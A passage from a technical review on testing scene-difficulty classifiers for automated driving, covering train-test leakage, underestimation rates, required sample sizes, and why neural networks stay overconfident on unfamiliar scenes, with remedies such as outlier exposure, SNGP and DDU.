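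Random splitting causes less trouble when every frame comes from a different scene. Zendel and colleagues built WildDash2 from about 5,000 difficult driving images from around the world and made sure that no two frames overlapped visually, so a random split cannot put neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets. The split still does not test novelty, because the same kinds of weather, road and camera appear in both sets.

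### Splits by recording, place, weather and scene type

Other splits keep larger groups of frames together. Each leaves some things in common between training and testing.

| Split by | What training and test scenes may still share | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Almost everything, including the same cars seconds apart | Memory of the recordings |
| Recording | Streets, buildings, weather, camera | New traffic in familiar places |
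| City | Weather, camera, common road layouts | New places and local customs |
| Weather | Streets, camera, kinds of object | Changed appearance |
| Scene type | City, weather, camera | New layouts and combinations |

Keeping each recording entirely in the training set or the test set is necessary but often not enough, because different cars drive down the same streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a path directly from sensor data. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split by region, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%, and trained the same models on the old and new splits. They compared both versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three models that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out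 of 100) when trained on the regional split, while a model without sensors scored only 1.5 points lower.

The loss occurred mostly at places that a training drive in the old split had passed in the same direction. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The models had evidently learned the streets themselves, and some drew road layouts that were not visible to any camera from the car's position.

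Testing both versions on the same scenes was important. When Poh and colleagues gave each version its own test set, as a benchmark normally would, one model appeared to lose only 0.3 points instead of 3.8, and the model without sensors appeared to improve, because the new test set had a different mix of scenes. An experiment with a held-out scene type has the same problem, so it should compare a classifier trained with that type to one trained without it, using the same test scenes for both.

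Leakage also affects nuScenes, the source of EneAD's real images. Poh and colleagues cite an overlap of about 85% in its standard split, and splitting the data by place instead cut one model's mapping accuracy by 59%. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) provides geographic splits for nuScenes, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, recommends separating data by place, time and features. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that Cityscapes, an older set of street images, already assigns each city to only one split.

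Holding out a whole city is a stricter test. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, two planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier found no loss for a third planner after the same removal, but they used partly re-rendered images, in which memory of a place may help less. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only in Boston had an average path error of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three parts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%.

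Singapore has different streets and vegetation from Boston, and its traffic drives on the left. Some cities are also harder than others, even for a model that has trained on them. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a single run in which a planner's average error in Singapore was 5.93 when its additional training left out Singapore, and 5.40 when that training included Singapore but left out Boston, so most of the error was not due to leaving Singapore out.

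Splits by weather, light or scene type can mix causes in the same way. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of ten driving scenarios, puts all three night scenarios in the test set. All three are urban and cloudy, so they provide no evidence about motorways at night. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a cleaner design. Its model learned from urban streets, intersections and roundabouts and was tested on faster roads from separate map regions, so it could not benefit from having seen the test locations.

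Testing on another dataset changes even more, since the cameras and locations differ and the annotators may have followed different rules about what counts as a car. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) warns that cross-dataset results mix the effects of different labels with those of different images.

New conditions do not always lower accuracy. In *WILDS* (2020), a simple classifier for whole driving images scored 87.1% on familiar times of day and 89.7% on new ones. It scored 87.9% on familiar locations and 86.9% on new ones. Detection and planning may be more sensitive. Some scene classifiers may also cope well with a new city, but only testing the classifier itself can show whether it does.

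### The underestimation rate

For safety, the most informative result is the share of hard scenes of a new type that the classifier rates too low:

$$\text{underestimation rate}=\frac{\text{hard held-out scenes given too low a level}}{\text{all hard held-out scenes}}$$

A classifier's accuracy can give no indication of how often it underestimates severe hazards. Zendel and colleagues trained classifiers to rate visual hazards in WildDash2 images as absent, low or high. They published the full counts of right and wrong answers, so the underestimation rate can be calculated from them.

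| Hazard | Accuracy | Severe frames | Rated too low | Underestimation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 91.4% | 90 | 49 | 54% |
| Underexposure | 78.5% | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 80.0% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| Poor view through the windscreen | 75.1% | 49 | 22 | 45% |
| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 94.4% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The classifier for unusual vehicles and clothing has the highest accuracy, but it rated none of the severe cases as severe, although there were only four. Its accuracy is high because 94% of the frames contain no such hazard. These classifiers predict the severity of a hazard rather than a detector's errors. The frames were split at random into training and test sets, so the rates apply to familiar kinds of scene.

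An underestimation rate should also be reported with the computation saved, because a classifier that puts every scene in level 4 never underestimates but saves nothing. Suppose the low-compute setting uses 1 unit of computation per scene and the strong setting uses 4. If the classifier sends 60% of ordinary traffic to the low-compute setting, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 units, 45% less than always using the strong setting. To compare two classifiers, engineers can adjust their thresholds until both save 45%, then measure how often each underestimates hard scenes of the held-out type.

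Advani and colleagues use a similar approach for planner failures. About 31% of plans failed overall. When their best monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of plans, 17% of the remaining plans failed.

A fair test of a scene classifier would have four steps.

1. Choose a scene type, such as roadworks at night, and remove all of it from the classifier's training data and from the data for setting thresholds. Take the test scenes from streets that are also absent from training.
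2. Run the detector on the test scenes and assign their true levels using the original score limits, not by dividing the new scenes into quarters. The detector must not have trained on these recordings.
3. Run the complete system, including any safeguard such as Monte Carlo dropout, and count the hard scenes that still get too low a level. Calling a level 4 scene level 1 is worse than calling it level 3, so count these errors separately.
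4. Repeat the test on the same scenes with a classifier that did train on the held-out type. The difference between the two rates is the effect of novelty.

The test result should cover only the held-out scene type. If a test mixes familiar and new scenes, a classifier can score well just by recognising which group is harder. Advani and colleagues saw this when predicting whether a planned path would end in the wrong direction. The driving command alone (such as "turn left") gave an AUC of 0.80, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

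### How many hard scenes a test needs

Finding no underestimates does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent hard scenes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 scenes, $p$ is about 1%, so a system that made no errors in this test could still underestimate one hard scene in a hundred. To lower $p$ to 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 hard scenes without an error.

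The calculation assumes that the scenes are independent, but frames from the same clip are not. If the classifier misclassifies a flooded road in one frame, it will probably misclassify it half a second later. A common correction divides the number of frames by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of frames per clip and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same clip. If the 300 frames come from 15 clips of 20 frames each, the divisor is $1+19\rho$.

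| Correlation within a clip | Effective number of scenes | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 (all frames agree) | 15 | 18% |

If there are no errors, the correlation cannot be estimated from the data, so the cautious choice is to count clips. A test with 300 independent hard scenes then needs 300 separate clips of the held-out type, twice as many as in the whole nuScenes validation set. Poh and colleagues deal with the same problem by resampling entire drives when they calculate the uncertainty of their scores. Resampling does not help when there are no errors, because every resample will also contain none.

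### Tests of failure predictors on new data

None of the tests above measures how often a difficulty classifier underestimates the difficulty of scenes from a held-out type at a stated saving. The closest evidence comes from failure predictors, which estimate whether a perception model or planner is making a mistake. Many of them use the model's internal features or output, so they have more information than a scene classifier that runs before the model or planner.

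Even on familiar data, results depend heavily on the detector and dataset. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a predictor to flag frames in which a detector missed at least one road user. They tested it on two driving-image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, but trained it separately for each.

| Detector | Share of error frames missed, KITTI | Share of error frames missed, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
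| DETR | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.9% | 3.1% |

The experiment that produced the 3.1% had an AUC of only 0.72, and the published scores imply that about 31% of the flags were false alarms. Keser and Knoll do not report what share of frames the predictor flagged, so it is unclear how disruptive acting on its warnings would be. On KITTI with DETR, a simpler predictor had a lower AUC (0.89 against 0.91) but missed only 6% of error frames. A good AUC therefore does not guarantee few misses at the threshold the car uses.

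A failure predictor can perform considerably worse when the weather changes. The one in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) rejects images in which a detector has probably overlooked a person. On familiar photographs, it raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, which cut misses by 56.6%. On photographs with unfamiliar weather, it raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%, which cut misses by 15.6%. Without the predictor, the detector did about equally well on both sets, so most of the drop in performance came from the predictor. These were general photographs, though, and a predictor trained on traffic might do better or worse.

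In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) tested how well they could predict a lane detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses lanes or reports false ones. They fitted the predictor on familiar driving images and applied it to new types of road, weather and times of day. Its average error was 0.117, so for a true score of 0.60 a typical estimate would be about 0.48 or 0.72. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.727. These results are good enough to identify conditions in which the detector does badly, but the method estimates performance over sets of images and does not directly choose a setting for the next frame.

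*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) already describes testing across datasets, with a detector trained on one driving dataset, its monitor trained on a second, and both tested on a third. This resembles what happens when a car leaves the conditions its engineers prepared for, but it also introduces differences in how the datasets are labelled.

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tried to predict failure by counting what the training data contains. They described each scene by combinations of nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following another vehicle. If a combination occurs $c$ times in training and $n$ occurrences count as enough, then

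$$\text{competence}=\frac{\min(n,c)}{n}\times(1-\text{complexity}).$$

With $n=1000$, a combination that occurs 200 times and has a complexity of 0.3 gets a competence of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Braat and colleagues trained a planner and counted combinations in Singapore, then tested both in Boston. Higher competence went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only −0.09 to −0.10, so competence explained about 1% of the variation in error. The nine patterns probably leave out most of what makes a scene hard. They don't cover weather or lighting, for instance, and a parking lot matches none of them.

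## Confidence: why a network can be sure about a scene unlike its training data

A wrong level does less harm if the classifier gives it a low probability, because the system can then escalate. The concern Xia and colleagues raise is therefore most serious if the classifier stays confident about scenes unlike its training data. For one large family of networks, confidence provably approaches 100% far from that data, but street scenes probably don't lie far enough away for this result to determine how confident the classifier will be. A more likely cause of misplaced confidence is that the network encodes a new scene almost exactly as it encodes a familiar one.

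### Softmax has no answer for "none of these"

With two levels, softmax confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A sunny street with logits of 9 and 5 and an ash-covered street with logits of −5 and −9 both get 98% confidence, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 4 in each case. The ash-covered street's low logits might be a sign that neither level fits.

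Training doesn't correct this. Every training scene is labeled with a level, and training raises the probability the network gives that level. No example trains the network to spread its probability evenly when a scene is strange. An even spread would also be ambiguous, because a familiar scene on the border between two levels produces one too.

### The ReLU theorem

Many image networks consist mostly of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become almost completely confident about nearly any input when it is multiplied by a large enough number.

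The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay on or off, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Each on-off pattern corresponds to a region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

1. Treat a picture $x$ as a list of pixel values and multiply them all by a growing factor $\alpha$. The results lie on a ray that starts at the origin, where every value is zero.
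2. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot come back to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit for level $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is a fixed list of weights and $a_k$ a constant.
4. Let $k$ be the level with the largest $v_k\cdot x$. Its lead over any other level $l$ is $\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x+(a_k-a_l)$. The first part grows without limit while the second stays the same.
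5. As every gap grows, softmax gives level $k$ a probability that approaches 100%.

The theorem allows convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output), and average or max pooling, but the last layer must be linear. Two levels must not have identical weights in the same region, because the gap between them would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem also does not cover the rare directions in which two levels tie exactly for the largest $v_k\cdot x$. The input must be able to grow without limit.

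The effect is easiest to follow in a two-class network without constants (biases). Multiplying the input by ten multiplies both logits, and the gap between them, by ten.

| Input multiplied by | Gap between logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The classifier has no more evidence in the last row than in the first. A common correction for overconfidence divides all logits by a constant, but the same overconfidence returns when the input is scaled by a larger factor. If the constant is 10, confidence in the fourth row drops back to 62%, but an input scaled by 100 gets 99.3%.

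Other kinds of classifier, such as radial basis function networks, behave differently. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every function is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of four levels gets a probability of about 25%. Hein and colleagues also proved this result.

Many newer networks also fall outside the theorem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales each input's features to a standard size, keeps the logits bounded. Swin-T, the encoder in EneAD, uses layer normalisation, so the theorem does not directly cover that classifier. But a bounded gap between logits can still be large, and a gap of 10 is enough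 for 99.995% confidence.

### Pixel values are bounded

The main objection to applying the theorem to driving is that a camera image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, because each pixel value is bounded, usually between 0 and 1. Multiplying a daylight picture's pixel values by ten would push most of them past pure white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem also does not give the distance at which a particular network becomes overconfident.

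The theorem's proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so more data or longer training cannot guarantee that confidence falls with distance. A correction applied only to the softmax output cannot guarantee this either.

Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on images with pixel values inside the valid range. They multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one of small photographs. After they clipped all pixel values to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence across four classifiers.

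Noise is a poor substitute for pictures of streets, so their results on real pictures matter more. The table shows results for an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of familiar pictures pass. This is the false acceptance rate, which researchers often call FPR95.

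| Pictures | Mean confidence | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 94.9% | – |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Objects from other categories (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Assorted photographs (ImageNet) | 75.7% | 69.8% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 81.8% |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar pictures, but it stayed far above the 10% that spreading probability evenly across the classes would give, and most unfamiliar pictures passed the threshold.

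Among unfamiliar pictures, the digit classifier was most confident on those that looked most like its training data. Its mean confidence was 99.1% on digits, 82.1% on handwritten letters, 65.4% on clothing and 49.2% on grey photographs. This pattern reverses far from the training data. A street with an unfamiliar hazard shares its road, sky and buildings with thousands of training scenes, so it is probably more like the letters than the photographs.

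A network's confidence in a particular level for a strange scene also depends partly on chance. Suppose engineers train two networks on the same data from different random starting points. On a familiar but ambiguous junction, both give levels 1 and 4 a probability of 50% each. On a strange scene, the first gives 95% to level 1 and 5% to level 4, and the second does the reverse. The average across the two networks is 50% for each level in both scenes, but each network alone is very confident about the strange one. A car that carries only the first network would get level 1 at 95%, with no sign that the second network disagrees.

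Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities are averaged. If its members disagree clearly more about picture A than about picture B, but the averaged probabilities are about equally uncertain for both, then at least one member must be less uncertain about A than about B.

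### When a new scene gets familiar features

An encoder summarises a picture in far fewer numbers than the picture contains, so it must discard some of the information. Suppose no training scene has standing water on the road. The classifier can predict the levels from traffic, light and weather, and training doesn't reward the encoder for representing the shine of water. When the car reaches a flooded underpass, the encoder may produce almost the same numbers as for a dry, empty one. Every later layer starts from those numbers, so the output and its high confidence would also be almost the same.

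Researchers call this overlap feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated it by training networks on handwritten digits and then testing them on pictures of clothing. The features of the clothing overlapped with those of the digits in two older kinds of network, but not in a third, which had residual connections and a limit on how far each layer can stretch distances.

Test accuracy cannot reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks on a toy task, classifying points that form two interlocking crescents. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but in one of them the features of the two classes were strongly correlated, which can make its uncertainty estimates unreliable. By the same reasoning, the 94.9% accuracy of EneAD's classifier is little evidence of how its encoder represents new scenes.

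Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that some overlap is inevitable when all training pictures come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. They divide a picture into class features, which help predict the label, and domain features, which mark the kind of picture it is. They then consider an ideal encoder $z$ that minimises

$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

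where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets how much predicting the label is worth. Keeping domain features raises the first term. It does nothing for the second, because the domain is the same in every training picture. The ideal encoder therefore keeps no domain features at all, although these are exactly what would identify a foreign picture.

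The proof assumes that domain features are independent of class features and that training compresses perfectly. Ordinary training does not minimise this formula directly, and real networks compress only partly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the lost information. They did find frequent failures in a classifier trained on microscope images of colon tissue and tested on eight foreign image sets, including digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. When they used softmax confidence to reject the foreign images, the false acceptance rate averaged 53%, and for pictures of textures it was 96%.

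### Why randomness in the last layers cannot help

EneAD's dropout rule repeats only the classification head, so it cannot distinguish a flooded underpass from a dry one if both have the same encoding. Scenes with similar encodings are nearly as hard to distinguish. Suppose each logit differs by at most 0.05 between the two scenes on every pass. The difference between any two logits then changes by at most 0.1, which can change a level's probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. If that probability is between 95% and 97% on all ten passes for the dry underpass, it is between 92.5% and 99.5% for the flooded one. The variance of ten probabilities in that range is at most 0.0012, far below EneAD's threshold of 0.02.

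Dropout inside the encoder or several separately trained encoders could do better, because each pass or encoder might lose different details. But all of these encoders learn from the same labels, which don't train them to represent water if none appeared in the training scenes. Both options also require running the encoder, the computationally heavy part of the classifier, several times for each scene.

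### Training for low confidence on noise

The most direct remedy is to train the network to be unsure about some inputs. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing random values, then blurring the result. The network learned the correct labels for the real pictures as usual, while training on the noise lowered its highest class probability until all classes were about equally likely.

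After this training, small changes to a noise picture could still make the CIFAR-10 classifier 98.5% confident. A stronger version, called ACET, therefore searches around each noise picture for the variant that produces the highest confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3, and trains on that variant instead. The search takes 40 steps per training batch, which makes training much slower, but the finished classifier takes no more computation to run.

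ACET barely changed the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate, which went from 8.9% to 8.4%. Mean confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise, the lowest possible value for ten classes, and from 80% to 26% on house numbers. But it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 and changed little on classrooms (73.8% to 74.5%) and assorted photographs (75.7% to 74.4%).

Training on noise thus helped with pictures that differ from ordinary photographs in their basic texture, but hardly helped with photographs of new things. A photograph of a street with an overturned lorry has the same texture as an ordinary street photograph, so there is little reason to expect training on noise to make a scene classifier less confident about it. The method might help with images from a failing camera.

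The theorem still applies after this training. The CIFAR-10 classifier again reached 99.9% confidence on scaled-up noise, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

### An extra class for everything else

Engineers can also add a "none of these" output to the classifier and train it on pictures that belong to none of the known classes. If this output is an ordinary extra class, its logit is linear like the others, so a known class may still have a higher logit far from the training data.

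Rashid and colleagues prevent this in a method called PreLoad by using the squares of the features. If $G(x)$ is the list of features that reaches the last layer, the extra logit is

$$z_{\text{none}}=w\cdot G(x)^2+b,$$

where every weight in $w$ is positive. The squares eventually outgrow any linear logit. For example, suppose there is a single feature $G$, a known class has the logit $3G$ and the extra class has $0.1G^2-5$. At $G=10$ the known class leads by 30 to 5. At $G=40$ the extra class leads by 155 to 120. Rashid and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, under conditions like those of the original theorem, the extra class wins for almost any input that is scaled up far enough.

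The extra class was trained on 300,000 random images. Two other classifiers were trained using the same images for comparison. One had an ordinary extra class. The other had no extra class and was trained to give all its classes equal probability on these images, a method called outlier exposure. The first row below uses noise scaled up 10,000 times. The other two rows average the false acceptance rate over six more realistic sets.

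| Classifier and test | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scaled-up noise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, six other sets | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, six other sets | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

PreLoad completely removed the problem of high confidence on inputs far from the training data, as the proof predicts. On the other sets it did about as well as the ordinary extra class, so most of the improvement there seems to come from having an extra class and 300,000 counterexamples, and little from the squared terms. Two of the six sets are noise, which makes the averages better than they would be for photographs alone.

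Squaring the features doesn't remove overlap between scenes. If a flooded underpass and a dry one have the same $G(x)$, they also have the same $G(x)^2$, so the extra class gets the same low probability for both. Training on a suitable counterexample could separate them. With random images, the network learns to reject kitchens and mountains, which a car's camera rarely records. Pictures of flooded roads would be more useful, but engineers who have them can label their difficulty and add them to the ordinary training set. The value of an extra class for a scene classifier therefore depends on how well the unusual images used in training represent unusual scenes missing from the collected data.

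Poor-quality pictures of familiar things can cause a different problem. As Rashid and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 photographs more heavily, the confidence of the classifier with an ordinary extra class became less accurate, possibly because distorted pictures resemble the counterexamples. In a car, this could mean extra escalations in rain, which is usually the less harmful error.

### Distance-aware networks

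A third remedy is to make the network's uncertainty depend on an input's distance from the training data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty always rises as an input moves away from that data. This requires both an encoder that keeps different pictures apart and an output layer that measures how far an encoding is from familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a distance-based output layer still gives high confidence to a new input if the encoder places its encoding among those of familiar inputs.

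The condition on the encoder $f$ is

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d\bigl(f(x_1),f(x_2)\bigr)\;\le\; K_U\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ is distance and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The left side stops the encoder from merging different pictures. The right side stops tiny changes in a picture from causing huge changes in its encoding.

Spectral normalisation helps networks approximately preserve distances between inputs by limiting how much each layer can stretch them. In a block with a residual connection, the output is $x+r(x)$. If $r$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c$ below 1, two inputs at distance $d$ end up between $(1-c)d$ and $(1+c)d$ apart, so they cannot merge. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$, the guaranteed minimum distance after ten blocks is only about a thousandth of the original.

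In practice, engineers often use looser limits. The settings in *probly* (2026) allow a factor of 6, at which this argument gives no lower limit. The left side also can't hold for every possible picture if the encoding has fewer numbers than the picture, because any continuous encoder would then give some different pictures the same encoding. Engineers therefore need to test image networks for distance-awareness by experiment.

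Distance between pictures is also a crude measure of novelty. Suppose a horse changes 0.5% of the pixel values in a stitched picture by 0.5 each, while a passing cloud changes all of them by 0.1. Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the cloud puts the picture nearly three times as far from the original as the horse does. An encoder that preserved these distances perfectly would therefore make the cloud seem more novel than the horse.

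#### SNGP and DDU

The best-known distance-aware network is SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each logit a variance as well as a value. The variance is small near training examples and grows away from them. SNGP then shrinks the logits according to their variance. For two classes, a common approximation is

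$$g'=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the logits and $\sigma^2$ its variance. A gap of 4 with no variance gives 98% confidence, but with a variance of 40 the gap shrinks to 0.98 and the confidence to 73%. The network runs only once per picture, which suits a scene classifier that has to save energy. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and considers it as good as an ensemble at detecting new inputs. It also notes that SNGP misses the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between separately trained networks.

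Mukhoti and colleagues found that a simpler output layer was enough. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax layer and uses spectral normalisation in the encoder. After training, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. DDU treats an encoding as new if it is unlikely under all of these distributions, whatever the softmax confidence. The table shows how well each method separated CIFAR-10 photographs from two other sets, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

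| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Five networks combined | 0.977 | 0.921 |

The differences are fairly small, especially on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble the training data more. On ImageNet-O, a harder set, softmax scored 0.51 with one common network, three networks combined scored 0.55, and DDU scored 0.59. Researchers chose those photographs because an ordinary network classified them confidently, so the set is deliberately hard for softmax. Even so, 0.59 is too close to guessing to be much use in a car. In the tests by Rashid and colleagues, DDU rejected all the scaled-up noise, but its false acceptance rate on the six other sets was 38% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Unlike PreLoad, DDU had no counterexamples to learn from.

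#### New inputs that are not far away

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained models on eleven chemical measurements of white wines, then checked whether the models were more uncertain about red wines. Most red wines lie far from the training data, so to remove distance as a clue, they ran a second test using only red and white wines at matching distances from the centre of the training data, about 134 of each. The table gives the AUC for telling red from white by uncertainty.

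| Method | All wines | Wines at matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Ten networks combined | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The last row shows that the measurements contain enough information to tell the matched wines apart. But SNGP and dropout performed close to chance, even though this version of dropout switched off units throughout the network. The matched red wines differ mainly in how their properties combine, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. Roadworks on a wet road at night are similar, since each part is familiar and only the combination is new. This was a single comparison on a small table of numbers, so it can only suggest what might happen with camera images.

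In a separate experiment on 13 datasets, Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation to eight methods of estimating uncertainty. For four methods that use a single network's features, it raised the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty by about 0.1. It did not improve dropout or ensembles. If this carries over to images, adding spectral normalisation to EneAD's encoder would do little to improve its dropout rule.

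Deeper networks without spectral normalisation also preserved distances less well, which is a concern because image encoders are usually much deeper than the networks in this experiment. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) presents a distance-aware head for vision transformers, a family that includes Swin-T. The method limits stretching only in the head, so it cannot separate scenes that the encoder has already merged.

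### A second encoder with broader training

Training a classifier on one domain removes the features that distinguish pictures from other domains, so Yang and colleagues add DINOv2, an encoder trained on a very wide range of images, and leave its weights unchanged. They treat a picture as coming from another domain if its DINOv2 features lie too far from those of the training pictures. They pass the remaining pictures to a detector that uses the classifier's own features. The table gives average false acceptance rates over ten datasets.

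| Method | Pictures from another domain | New categories in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Distance in the classifier's features | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Distance in DINOv2 features | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 first, then the classifier's features | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The second encoder almost solved the problem of images from outside the domain but did not help with new categories within it. Yang and colleagues mention construction zones as an example of what a driving model might meet outside its domain. But a construction zone is seen through the same camera as the training scenes and shows the same kind of road, so the right-hand column may be a better guide to how the filter would handle one. If so, the filter would detect a badly faulty camera more reliably than a loose horse.

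Varied training data makes the filter weaker. Yang and colleagues set the distance limit so that 99% of training pictures pass. In a collection of rock photographs, a few odd pictures, including one of a marble countertop, raised the limit so much that 52.5% of foreign pictures also passed. Lowering the limit so that only 98% of training pictures pass cut this to 27.9% but caused about twice as many false alarms. A large driving dataset probably contains many such oddities, and its engineers would face the same choice.

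## Underestimation: when errors on new scenes fall on the easy side

High confidence does not indicate which way an error goes. A classifier can be 98% sure that a scene is level 4, or that it is level 1, and be wrong. Xia and colleagues warn that classifiers may underestimate unseen scenes, but they do not explain why. There are three possible reasons: no classifier can rate the hardest scenes too high, the classifier may rely on cues such as daylight that are unrelated to the new hazard, and its ratings may drift toward the average of its training labels. Misleading cues are the best explanation for confident underestimates, though most of the evidence comes from models that recognise objects.

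### The top of the scale

Any error on a level 4 scene is an underestimate, because the scale has no level 5, and any error on a level 1 scene is an overestimate. If a new kind of scene gave the classifier no useful information, so that it output each of the four levels a quarter of the time whatever the true level, it would underestimate three quarters of level 4 scenes and no level 1 scenes.

| True level | Rated too low | Correct | Rated too high |
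|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

If the true levels are evenly spread, the classifier underestimates 37.5% of scenes and overestimates 37.5%. If instead 60% of the new scenes are level 4 and 13.3% are at each of the other three levels, underestimates rise to 0.6 × 75% + 0.133 × (0% + 25% + 50%) = 55%, and overestimates fall to 20%. The errors fall on the easy side because most of the scenes are hard, even though the classifier is no more likely to answer "easy" than before.

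If the average true level is $m$, this classifier underestimates a share $(m-1)/4$ of scenes and overestimates a share $(4-m)/4$, so underestimates are more common whenever $m$ is above 2.5.

A related argument applies to classifiers that do better than guessing. If 60% of new scenes are level 4 but the classifier rates only 25% of new scenes as level 4, then at least 35% of new scenes are level 4 scenes with too low a rating. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses the general form of this bound, in which the mismatch between predicted and true class shares sets a minimum for the error rate. The true shares are unknown without labels from the new conditions, so the method assumes that they are close to those in the training data. That assumption is wrong for a new kind of scene that is mostly hard.

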